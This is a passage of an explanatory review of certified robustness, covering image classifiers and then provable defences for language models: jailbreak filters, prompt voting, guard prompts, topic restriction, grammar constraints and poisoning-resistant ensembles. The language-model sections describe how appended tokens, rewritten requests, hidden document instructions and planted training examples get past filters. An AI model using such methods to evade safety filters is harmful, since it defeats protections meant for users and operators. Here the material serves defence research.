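Melis and colleagues' own method, AD-CERT, trains one network to copy another instead of using the attack loss. They first train a "teacher" network on attacked pictures, without intervals. They then train a "student" network of the same seven-layer design to answer attacked pictures as the teacher answers the unaltered ones. The student's training also includes the interval loss. As they reduced the weight of the interval loss on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes, clean accuracy rose steadily, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

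The teacher is a useful baseline because it has the same architecture and lacks only the interval training. The table gives CIFAR-10 results from Melis and colleagues, with all radii measured in the ℓ∞ norm. SortNet is a different kind of network, built so that no output can change by more than the largest change to any input value.

| Network | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
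|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, uncertified | 88.7% | about 0 | 73.6% | about 0 |
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| AD-CERT student | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

The student's clean accuracy is 9.5 points below the teacher's at the smaller radius and 19.9 points below at the larger one, relative drops of 11% and 27%. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the gap is only 0.2 points, and the student's certified accuracy is 98.5%.

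The verifier certified none of the first ten pictures for the teachers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Yet the teachers are more accurate than the students under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. They classify 72.4% and 42.0% of pictures correctly at the two radii, compared with 68.4% and 36.7% for the students. At 8/255, the student's certified accuracy is within one percentage point of its accuracy under attack. The verifier therefore misses very few safe pictures, and a better one would raise certified accuracy very little.

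The teachers are themselves partly restricted, because training on attacked pictures lowers accuracy. The best ordinary networks score above 99% on CIFAR-10, about 20 and 45 points above the two students, though they are also much larger. The measured loss in accuracy also depends on the choice of teacher. Another teacher that Melis and colleagues trained at 8/255 reached 79.0% clean accuracy with almost the same robustness, and the student would be 25 points below that one.

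### How much of the loss was poor tuning

SABR and MTL-IBP have many settings besides τ and α, and most papers report only one combination. CTBench, a code library and benchmark from 2025, compared the competing methods under the same conditions and tried up to 250 combinations for each. But it chose settings for certified accuracy alone, which often lowered clean accuracy.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched for each method's Pareto front of clean and certified accuracy. They ran three searches of 100 trials per method, using a statistical model to pick promising settings. They scored the trials with a quick, incomplete verifier, then checked the networks on the front with a slow, complete one. The table compares some of their results with those in the methods' original papers or an improved early version. CROWN-IBP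 is a variant of IBP that computes tighter final bounds.

| Test (ℓ∞ radius) | Method | Earlier clean / certified | Retuned clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (2/255) | CROWN-IBP | 71.5% / 54.0% | 76.8% / 59.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (2/255) | SABR | 79.2% / 62.8% | 82.0% / 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | IBP | 48.9% / 35.0% | 52.6% / 35.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet (1/255) | SABR | 28.9% / 20.5% | 40.6% / 28.9% |
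| Tiny ImageNet (1/255) | MTL-IBP | 37.6% / 26.1% | 39.8% / 30.5% |

On Tiny ImageNet, better settings alone raised SABR's clean accuracy by almost 12 points and its certified accuracy by 8. Poor tuning therefore caused part of the accuracy drop that earlier papers attributed to certification. The older methods improved considerably when training shifted gradually between the ordinary and worst-case losses, a step that later researchers had dropped as unnecessary.

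The retuned results also weaken the claim that AD-CERT leads the field. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with the CTBench figures. On Tiny ImageNet, it reached 40.1% clean and 28.2% certified accuracy. The retuned MTL-IBP has nearly the same clean accuracy and about two points more certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT has half a point more certified accuracy than the best retuned MTL-IBP network and 0.7 points less clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point as noise because repeated training runs varied by that much. Melis and colleagues also report an advantage of up to 5.4 points over CC-DIST, a rival method that copies a teacher. That figure comes from their own rerun of CC-DIST, which scored 59.8%, while its author had published 64.6%.

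No single method is best in every setting. At small radii, SABR gives the best clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the best certified accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, every method Kaulen and colleagues tested, including plain IBP, supplies part of the combined front. Certified accuracy at that radius has barely risen, from 35.0% with an improved IBP in 2021 to 35.8% with AD-CERT in 2026, although clean accuracy rose by almost five points in the same period.

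Most of these scores are also too high, because researchers commonly choose settings by their score on the test pictures, which are supposed to stand in for unseen pictures. Kaulen and colleagues did the same so that others could compare results, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a fifth of the training pictures for tuning instead. The new fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. Setting pictures aside leaves fewer to train on, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, the loss of accuracy on new pictures is probably larger than the tables suggest.

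Verification was slow. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, checking the CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours for MTL-IBP and 1,585 hours for SABR. A limit of 100 seconds reduced these times to 208 and 227 hours and produced the same fronts. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify. A product that needed a certificate for each incoming picture would have to keep doing this computation for as long as it was in use.

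### Networks with a limited rate of change

A Lipschitz network has a known limit, L, on how fast its output can change. An alteration of ℓ2 size r moves the list of label scores by at most L × r. The lead of one label over another can shrink by at most √2 × L × r, where the factor √2 arises because the two scores can move in opposite directions. The label therefore cannot change within a radius of

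r = lead / (√2 × L)

Suppose L is 1, the winning label scores 1.7 and the runner-up scores 1.2. The lead is then 0.5 and the certified radius is 0.35, which is enough to cover a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) but not a radius of 1. A single run of the network produces both the answer and the certificate, so no separate verifier is needed.

The limit for a whole network is at most the product of the limits for its layers. If each of 32 layers can stretch distances by 10%, the product is about 21, and every certified radius shrinks by that factor compared with a limit of 1. Designers therefore build the layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length.

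This restriction reduces what a network can learn. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures this capacity by how well a network could fit random labels, and shows that an upper bound on it is proportional to L. A network with little capacity cannot give every training picture a large lead. Earlier training objectives were designed to enlarge all the leads at once. Lai and colleagues instead reduce the reward for pictures that already have a large lead, which frees capacity for the others. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. Adding a new kind of orthogonal layer and changing the architecture raised it to 37.6%, and clean accuracy rose from 47.3% to 49.3%.

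The certificate also depends on the layers actually being orthogonal. Lai and colleagues point out that one earlier design, SOC, approximates its layers with a finite number of terms, so it may exceed the limit. Another, LOT, lost orthogonality in their tests with some starting weights. A certificate from such a network could be false even though the theorem behind it is correct.

### LipNeXt on ImageNet

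Earlier Lipschitz networks for ImageNet had fewer than 100 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with one and two billion.

An ordinary training step adds a correction to a matrix, and the sum is no longer orthogonal. Many earlier designs rebuilt an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted numbers at every step, which took a lot of computation. LipNeXt instead multiplies each matrix by a small rotation. It approximates the rotation with a few terms of a series and removes the accumulated error once per pass through the training data.

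The network also needs a way to combine information from neighbouring parts of a picture. Most image networks use convolutions, which take weighted sums of nearby values. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution acting on a single channel preserves length only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the channel and possibly reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, divided among the four directions, and leaves the rest in place. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%. The designers also had to leave out attention, the central component of modern language models, because its rate of change has no straightforward limit.

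The table gives ImageNet results, with radii measured in the ℓ2 norm. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius. LiResNet is an older Lipschitz network, and BRONet is Lai and colleagues' network.

| Network | Parameters | Extra generated pictures | Clean / certified, 36/255 | Clean / certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
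| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

The larger LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters as BRONet. Its clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher than that of BRONet with generated images, but its certified accuracy is only half a point higher. Size made a much bigger difference at a radius of 1, where LipNeXt's clean accuracy is more than twice LiResNet's.

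CoCa, an unrestricted Google classifier similar in size to the larger LipNeXt, reached 91.0% in 2022. At the smaller radius, LipNeXt is at least 34 points behind the best unrestricted classifier and makes almost five times as many mistakes. At a radius of 1, it is 50 points behind. Part of this gap comes from CoCa's training on billions of additional pictures. ConvNeXt, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet alone, reaches about 84%, 27 points above LipNeXt at the smaller radius. Hu and colleagues do not report results for an unrestricted version of LipNeXt, so the exact share of the gap caused by the restriction is unknown.

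In return for this loss of accuracy, the owner gets protection against very small alterations to an image. A 224 × 224 pixel image has about 150,000 colour values, and a guarantee with a radius of 36/255 covers changes of one step on the 0–255 scale to fewer than 1% of them.

Hu and colleagues tested how network size affects the result by training networks of different shapes on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with an ℓ2 radius of 1. Width is the number of channels in each layer.

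| Width, with 32 layers | Clean | Certified | Layers, with width 2,048 | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% | 8 | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% | 16 | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% | 32 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% | 64 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% | 128 | 47.5% | 26.8% |

Each step in width doubled the number of parameters and added 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy and 2.3 to 3.2 points of clean accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Going from 8 to 16 layers helped more than any step in width, adding 12.8 points of clean accuracy and 2.3 of certified accuracy. Depth added little beyond 32 layers, and certified accuracy stopped rising beyond 64.

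In a further comparison of networks with one billion parameters, the 32-layer network had the highest certified accuracy, at 30.0%, against 28.6% to 29.6% for the other shapes. This ranking is weaker than it looks, because the network with 128 layers and a width of 2,048 appears in both experiments and had 26.8% certified accuracy in one and 28.9% in the other, a larger difference than any between the shapes.

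### Generated training pictures

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, and large certified networks start to memorise them. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy began to fall. Adding pictures generated by a diffusion model solved the problem. A version with 512 million parameters then reached 92.7% clean accuracy, with certified accuracy of 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 55.8% at three times that radius. Its clean accuracy is close to the 93.8% that ordinary training gave in the separation study by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, but about six points below that of the best unrestricted networks.

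Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, tested the same remedy on four earlier Lipschitz designs. Their image generator was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images, so it added no outside photographs. The best mix was 70% generated images and 30% real ones. The largest LOT network's certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 rose from 64.4% to 69.1%, and its clean accuracy rose from 76.6% to 81.4%. SortNet reached 54.8% clean accuracy and 41.8% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. That certified accuracy was well above that of any of the interval-trained networks.

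Certified accuracy rose most where the generated images most narrowed the gap between a network's accuracy on its training images and on new ones. Some of the accuracy lost on small datasets is therefore due to a shortage of data. Using more than a million generated images added little, whatever the size of the network. Altstidl and colleagues also found that generated images severely damaged training based on interval bounds, so they don't help those methods improve at 8/255, where progress has stalled.

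### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing classifies a picture by majority vote over noisy copies of it. The certified ℓ2 radius is r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)], where σ is the noise strength and p₁ and p₂ bound the top class's and runner-up's shares of the vote. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

An alteration of size r shifts every noisy copy by r. The worst case is a flat border between the labels, perpendicular to the shift. The winner's share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ), and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + r/σ). In the example, both shares reach 50% at a shift of 0.64, so no smaller alteration can change the winner, whatever the classifier.

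Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this radius in 2019 and certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised the figure to 71% without training any new models. They used a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy, then passed the cleaned picture to a classifier.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2026) gives results for Carlini and colleagues' method at several noise levels. At σ = 0.5, the method correctly classifies 74.4% of unaltered ImageNet images and has 52.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1. BEiT, the classifier inside the system, scores just under 89% on its own, so smoothing lowers accuracy on unaltered images by about 14 points. At σ = 1.0, the drop is about 33 points.

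LipNeXt reaches 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at the same ℓ2 radius of 1. Smoothing does so much better partly because it can use any classifier, including one trained on a larger set of images, while LipNeXt had to be built and trained from scratch under its restriction. But smoothing is far slower. Sun and colleagues took 14 seconds on one graphics card to certify a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 noisy copies, and even an answer without a certificate takes about 100 runs of the classifier, compared with one run for a Lipschitz network.

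Hu and colleagues also object that smoothing's certificates have a small chance of being wrong, typically set at 0.1%, which they consider unacceptable where security is critical. Reducing that chance requires more noisy copies, but not as many as they suggest. When all the copies agree, the lower bound on the winning class's share is α^(1/N), where α is the chance of error and N is the number of copies. Doubling N therefore reduces α from one in a thousand to one in a million with the same bound.

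The noise level σ also limits the certified radius. With 10,000 noisy copies of an image and a 0.1% chance of error, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of no more than 3.2σ. Light noise gives good accuracy at small radii but no certificate at large ones, while heavy noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy even at small ones. Sun and colleagues try to avoid this tradeoff by varying the noise from image to image.

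Their system uses a separate network to pick a noise level for the picture, then smooths the classifier at that level. An attacker might alter the picture to change the noise level, so the system also smooths the network that picks it and certifies a radius within which the noise level stays the same. The final radius is the smaller of this radius and the classifier's. Sun and colleagues proved that the certificate holds as long as the noise level is constant within that final radius. The extra stage raises the time per picture by 60%, from 14.1 to 22.6 seconds.

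The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at different ℓ2 radii. Multiscale is an earlier method that also varies the noise.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed noise, σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0 |
| Fixed noise, σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| Multiscale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 21.3% | 11.4% | 5.3% |
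| Dual smoothing | 70.5% | 45.3% | 24.7% | 12.5% | 6.7% |

Sun and colleagues emphasise dual smoothing's relative gains over Multiscale of 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 15.7% at a radius of 1, which are about 6 and 3 percentage points. A fixed σ of 0.5 beats dual smoothing at every radius they report up to 1.25, although they fine-tuned the classifier for dual smoothing and not for fixed noise. Dual smoothing beats every fixed level on CIFAR-10 at radii from 1.5 to 2.5, but only by one to two points. On ImageNet, one of the two fixed levels beats it at every radius they report. Dual smoothing is useful to an operator who needs some protection at large radii but cannot accept the loss of accuracy that heavy fixed noise causes at small ones.

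### What a certificate is worth

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. A certificate guarantees only that a picture's label stays the same under small changes, so an attacked picture can also be certified with the wrong label. Researchers running benchmarks know the correct labels and count only correct answers, but the operator of a working system does not know them and cannot tell from a certificate whether someone has tampered with the picture.

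An operator can still conclude that any attack left a picture's label unchanged if the attacker can alter pictures by at most ε and the picture the system receives has a certified radius of at least ε. The original picture then lies within that radius, so it would have received the same label. Cullen and colleagues accept that an attacker limited in this way cannot change the label, but add that the label may still be wrong. Such an error would be an ordinary classifier mistake, which is a separate problem from an attack.

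The disagreement therefore depends on whether real attackers stay within the limit, and here the objection is strong. Rotating a picture slightly or putting a sticker on a road sign changes the image by far more than any radius in this section. An attacker can also make changes that are small by a different measure from the certified one, such as slight changes to every pixel when the certificate uses ℓ2. Cullen and colleagues argue that certified radii are often too small to exclude alterations that people cannot see. They also warn that certificates can help an attacker, who can skip searching within the certified radius, and they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

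Cullen and colleagues consider two objections to their position. The first is that any improvement in security is worth having, even if it is incomplete. They agree in principle, but expect that the word "guarantee" will lead organisations to neglect other protections. The second is that these methods are still research tools for specialists, who understand the limits. They answer that managers and customers without that knowledge will eventually rely on the results. Both answers are predictions about how people will behave, and the support for them is mainly a comparison with differential privacy, where observers have warned that formal guarantees could become advertising. Cullen and colleagues do not support them with cases of organisations misled by a robustness certificate.

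The main argument for certificates is that new attacks cannot invalidate them. Altstidl and colleagues note that more sophisticated attacks have repeatedly defeated empirical defences, whereas a certificate holds against every attack within its radius. How much this matters depends on how far one trusts existing attacks to find a model's weaknesses. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the uncertified teacher of Melis and colleagues classifies 42.0% of images correctly under AutoAttack, while the certified student is guaranteed to classify 35.8% correctly. A new attack would have to lower the teacher's accuracy by about six points before the student became the more robust of the two. The teacher would still be 20 points more accurate on unaltered images.

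## Language models with proven limits on what they write

A robustness certificate for an image covers small changes to its pixels. Small changes are harder to define for text, because replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a request. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a crime also has no reason to keep the changes small. Researchers have therefore proved narrower guarantees for language models, such as that added gibberish cannot hide a harmful request from a filter, or that the output always fits a given grammar. The measured loss in usefulness ranges from almost nothing to about half of a model's useful answers.

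### Filters that added text cannot fool

Many chatbots run a filter that classifies each prompt as harmful or harmless before the model answers. Attackers can often get past it by adding a string of tokens (words or word fragments) to the prompt. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gave the first certificate against this attack. Its procedure, erase-and-check, removes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. It runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful prompt, one of the versions checked is the original prompt, so the procedure blocks the attack whenever the filter flags the original.

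The proof uses the filter's own classifications as the standard, so it does not require a definition of harm. A filter built on the language model Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 harmful test prompts, and a small classifier called DistilBERT, trained for the task, flagged all 120 of the harmful prompts it was tested on. These detection rates are also certified to hold whatever text an attacker adds within the limit.

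The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The counts below are for a prompt of 30 tokens, including the attacker's additions.

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Limit | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 tokens | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 tokens | 411 |
| Scattered anywhere | 6 tokens | 768,212 |

In tests by Kumar and colleagues, the DistilBERT version took 0.3 seconds per prompt for a single block of up to 30 tokens. For scattered tokens, it took 0.32 seconds with a limit of two tokens and 28 seconds with a limit of six.

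Each check also adds a chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged one harmless text in a thousand, and its errors were independent, 21 checks would block 2% of harmless prompts and 411 checks would block 34%. The measured results were better. When defending against text added at the end, the Llama 2 version blocked about 3% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version about 2%. DistilBERT did almost as well against a block placed anywhere, probably because its training data included shortened harmless prompts. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy in that test fell once the limit passed 12 tokens.

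ChatGPT had written those harmless prompts, and DistilBERT's training examples came from the same collection as its test prompts. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, found a much larger loss when they used 541 requests with precise requirements, such as a letter written entirely in lower case, and counted how often the answers met them. Erase-and-check lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B from 61.6% to 34.4%, a relative loss of 44%, and that of GPT-3.5-turbo from 63.2% to 47.2%. The 2–3% figure is therefore a poor guide to the loss in ordinary use. In the same retest, AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that rewrites the whole request and so falls outside the certificate, still succeeded 34% of the time against the protected Qwen model.

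### Voting over altered prompts

In the text version of randomized smoothing, the system decides whether to refuse a prompt by taking a vote across randomly altered copies of it. An early version, SmoothLLM, changes random characters. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this assumption rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks falls exponentially as more characters change instead of dropping suddenly to zero.

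Lin and colleagues add a repair step, such as correcting spelling or paraphrasing, after the random changes. If the vote favours answering, the model answers the original prompt, so a harmless request that passes the vote is only delayed. Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.6% unprotected, 58.0% with this defence and 31.3% with SmoothLLM. Processing ten copies took 7.7 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for one.

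Their theorem states that a vote over N copies refuses an attacked prompt with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy separately draws a refusal with probability of at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

For ten copies and ε = 5%, that is 89%. Nobody can know this probability for an attack that does not exist yet. The theorem proves that voting helps if this condition holds, but only tests can show whether it does, so the defence remains empirical.

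Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, assume only a limit on how many tokens the attacker changes. In one of their schemes, the system hides each token with probability β. If the attacker changes d tokens, a share β^d of the copies hides all of them, and on those copies the detector sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. If it flags a share p of the copies of the original prompt, it flags at least

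p − (1 − β^d)

of the copies of the attacked one. Suppose that the system hides 90% of tokens and the detector still flags every copy. After six changes it flags at least 53% of the copies, which is a majority, but after seven the bound falls to 48%. Protection against even six changed tokens thus requires a detector that recognises harm from a tenth of the words.

A related scheme, which replaces tokens at random, certified a detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. When the attacker could change only a region at the end of the prompt, the average was 6.41 for a detector based on Llama-3-8B. These averages are limited partly because a harmful request may depend on just two words, an action and its target, and replacing both turns it into a different request.

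Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report an average radius of 14.6 tokens with 70% of the tokens visible, but their proof does not support this figure. The theorem requires the winning verdict to lead by more than 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the share of copies that hide every changed token, whereas the proof gives a threshold of 2 − 2ρ. With 70% of tokens visible, a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies, which is enough to decide the vote, so a correct certificate would not cover even one changed token.

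### A cap on missed attacks

A weaker kind of guarantee limits the share of attacks that a filter misses, without promising to stop any particular one. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) uses a general language model as the filter and searches for the best wording of its instructions. The method accepts a wording only if labelled examples show, with 90% confidence, that the filter misses no more than a chosen share of attacks. For example, a single wording fixed in advance meets a 10% cap if the filter catches all of 22 randomly drawn attacks, since a filter with a higher miss rate would catch all 22 less than 10% of the time. Choosing among 20 wordings raises the required number of attacks to 51.

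The table shows results for gpt-5.4-mini with the more successful of the two search methods. BIPIA contains instructions hidden in documents, and Deepset contains attacks that users type directly.

| Instructions to the filter | BIPIA: attacks missed | BIPIA: harmless passed | Deepset: attacks missed | Deepset: harmless passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 38% | 93% | 35% | 97% |
| Cap of 10% | 1% | 78% | 4% | 94% |
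| Cap of 20% | 14% | 85% | 5% | 99% |
| Cap of 30% | 18% | 89% | 9% | 100% |

The strictest cap lowers performance by 15 percentage points on BIPIA and 3 on Deepset, while the looser caps do not lower it on either. The cap holds only while attacks resemble the labelled examples, and it does not cover an attacker who keeps trying new versions until one passes.

Ordinary filters seem hard to certify after training. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers to detect toxic text and recorded the internal values each computed for 10,000 toxic examples. They enclosed these values in boxes and calculated the lowest score at any point in a box. Every configuration they tried contained points that the classifier would pass as harmless. These points may not correspond to any real text, and the method cannot recover such text, so the result rules out this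 proof but does not demonstrate a working attack.

### Keeping a model on its subject

A company may want its medical chatbot to answer only medical questions, however cleverly a user asks for something else. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, enforce this with a second, much smaller "guide" model that has learned only from text on the permitted subject. The main model writes an answer y of N tokens to the prompt x, with probability L(y|x). The guide never sees the prompt and gives the same answer a probability G(y). The system accepts the answer only if

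log₂ [L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ k × N

where k sets the strictness. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times in all, and then declines to answer. Any answer that it accepts had a probability of at most 2^(kN) × G(y) on each attempt, so for every possible prompt

probability of writing y ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

The right-hand side does not contain the prompt, so no wording of the prompt can raise the bound.

With k = 5, one attempt and 20-token answers, the bound is 2^(−20), or about one in a million, if the guide gives each token of an off-topic answer a probability of 1/64. If it gives each token of a medical answer a probability of 1/8, the bound is above 1, so it does not restrict the answer.

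In the medical test, the main model was Llama-3-8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. Emde and colleagues chose k so that the bound was at most 10⁻⁵ for every answer in a set of non-medical answers. The system then rejected 15% of genuine medical answers. On PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research, the score fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. At a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, it fell to 47.7%, which is 25.7 points below the original score.

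The looser bound is weak against a persistent attacker. An attacker who sends ten requests a second, using a prompt that reaches the bound, would get a particular off-topic answer about once every three hours. For an operator who handles that many requests and can tolerate one such answer a year, Emde and colleagues suggest a bound of roughly 10⁻⁹. The resulting loss must lie between the two measured losses. But most off-topic answers have much lower bounds than the worst one. With k set to reject 10% of on-topic answers, 95% of the off-topic examples had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰.

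More seriously, the certificate limits the probability of each answer separately. If a hundred thousand different off-topic answers each had a probability of 10⁻⁵, the model would be certain to give one of them. Adding up the bounds for all possible off-topic texts is not feasible, so there is no useful proven limit on the total probability of leaving the subject. The guide also does not account for context. In the paper's example, "Once a year" is a sensible reply from a tax chatbot asked about filing a return, but the system might also accept it as advice on how often to shower. The guide cannot distinguish true medical claims from false ones either, which would require a system that withholds doubtful claims.

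### Output that must fit a grammar

Constrained decoding guarantees that every finished output of a language model follows a set grammar. The model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A small program tracks the text so far and gives zero probability to every token that could not continue a valid text. The model then chooses among the remaining tokens. If the grammar permits only "yes" or "no", no prompt can make the model give a third answer. The proof covers the form of the finished text but not whether it is true, and an output that reaches a length limit may be incomplete.

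Restricting a model's output to a grammar can make its answers worse. Language models often solve a problem by writing out the steps, and a grammar that accepts only a final number prevents this. Suppose a model would begin with "Let" 90% of the time and with a digit 1% of the time. The grammar forces it to begin with a digit, so it has to start its answer before working through the problem.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) compared several degrees of restriction. When models first answered freely and then converted the answer to the required format, nearly all scored the same as they did with free answers alone. Llama 3 8B was a small exception because it occasionally converted answers incorrectly. Stricter formats could hinder tasks that need reasoning. But on DDXPlus, a classification dataset, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode, a setting that enforces a standard data format.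 The paper suggests that a short list of permitted answers prevents mistakes in selecting one.

The conversion result suggests that much of the harm comes from constraining the reasoning as well as the answer. CRANE, a decoding method from 2025, lets the model reason in free text and applies the grammar only to the parts that need it. Many current models already write their reasoning separately before the answer, so an operator can leave the reasoning unrestricted. The 2024 scores are therefore weak evidence that such constraints make today's products perform worse, at least where the format has room for everything the answer needs.

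### Protection against poisoned training data

An attacker can also plant examples in a model's training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) splits the data into separate parts called shards, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every token. A planted example affects only the shard that contains it, so it can change at most one vote. Moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up cuts the lead by two, so k planted examples cannot change the winning token if its lead is at least 2k + 1. With 20 shards, even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to withstand at most nine planted examples.

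Longer texts are harder to protect because changing one token changes the context for every later token. Ghitu and Wicker tested three models with between one and four billion parameters, using 20 shards of data on which of two answers people prefer. Against one planted example, simple voting could guarantee only that about the first six tokens would stay the same. A more elaborate vote-counting rule raised this to about eight.

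The guarantees were longer when they ruled out only a specific harmful answer and allowed harmless changes. One planted example could not force such an answer within the first 20 to 25 tokens on average, and nine examples could not force it within the first eight or nine tokens. If the attack had to succeed on many prompts at once, the guaranteed length was about 26 tokens (roughly one sentence) against one planted example and at least 21 tokens against nine.

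In a second experiment, the models learned to choose among 150 software tools. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples into 500 shards of 100. In the median case, an attacker would have needed to corrupt at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different tool. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the same model without this training. A better baseline for measuring lost usefulness would be one model trained on all 50,000 examples. Each member of the ensemble learned from only 100, so the loss in quality could be large.

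The slowdown is clearer. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics card took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel restores the speed but doesn't reduce the computation. Training only the last three layers of each model made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median protection fell to 163 examples.

The ensembles did better against a real attack than the certificates guarantee. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, far beyond any certified amount, the attack's highest success rate against a single model was 48.9%, compared with 5.7% against the corresponding ensemble of 20.

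### Limits on copying protected works

Splitting the training data can also limit copying. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) defines "near access-freeness" by comparing a model with one trained without a given protected work. In the strictest version, a model meets the definition with parameter k if no output to a given prompt is more than 2^k times as likely as it would be from the comparison model. When k is small, the protected model will almost never write a page of a novel that a model trained without the novel would almost never write.

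The method divides the works into two halves and trains a model on each. For every possible output, it takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescales these so they add up to 1. The first model may give a high probability to text from a novel in its half, but the second wasn't trained on that novel and gives the text a very low probability. The value of k depends on how much the two models' probabilities overlap. If the smaller probabilities add up to 1/4, rescaling multiplies them by four, so k is 2. The method fails if copies of the same novel end up in both halves.

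The paper reports that language and image models protected in this way showed no significant drop in quality and sometimes improved. The operator still has to train two models, each on half the data, and run both.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still enable word-for-word copying. The guarantee covers a single prompt written independently of the training data, but not a series of prompts, because small permitted increases in likelihood multiply. If each of 50 answers may be four times as likely as under the comparison model, the whole series may be 4⁵⁰ times as likely, which is no practical limit. The guarantee can also fail for a single prompt that contains only a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect. Differential privacy, which limits the influence of every training record, is a stricter condition.

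### Coverage and cost

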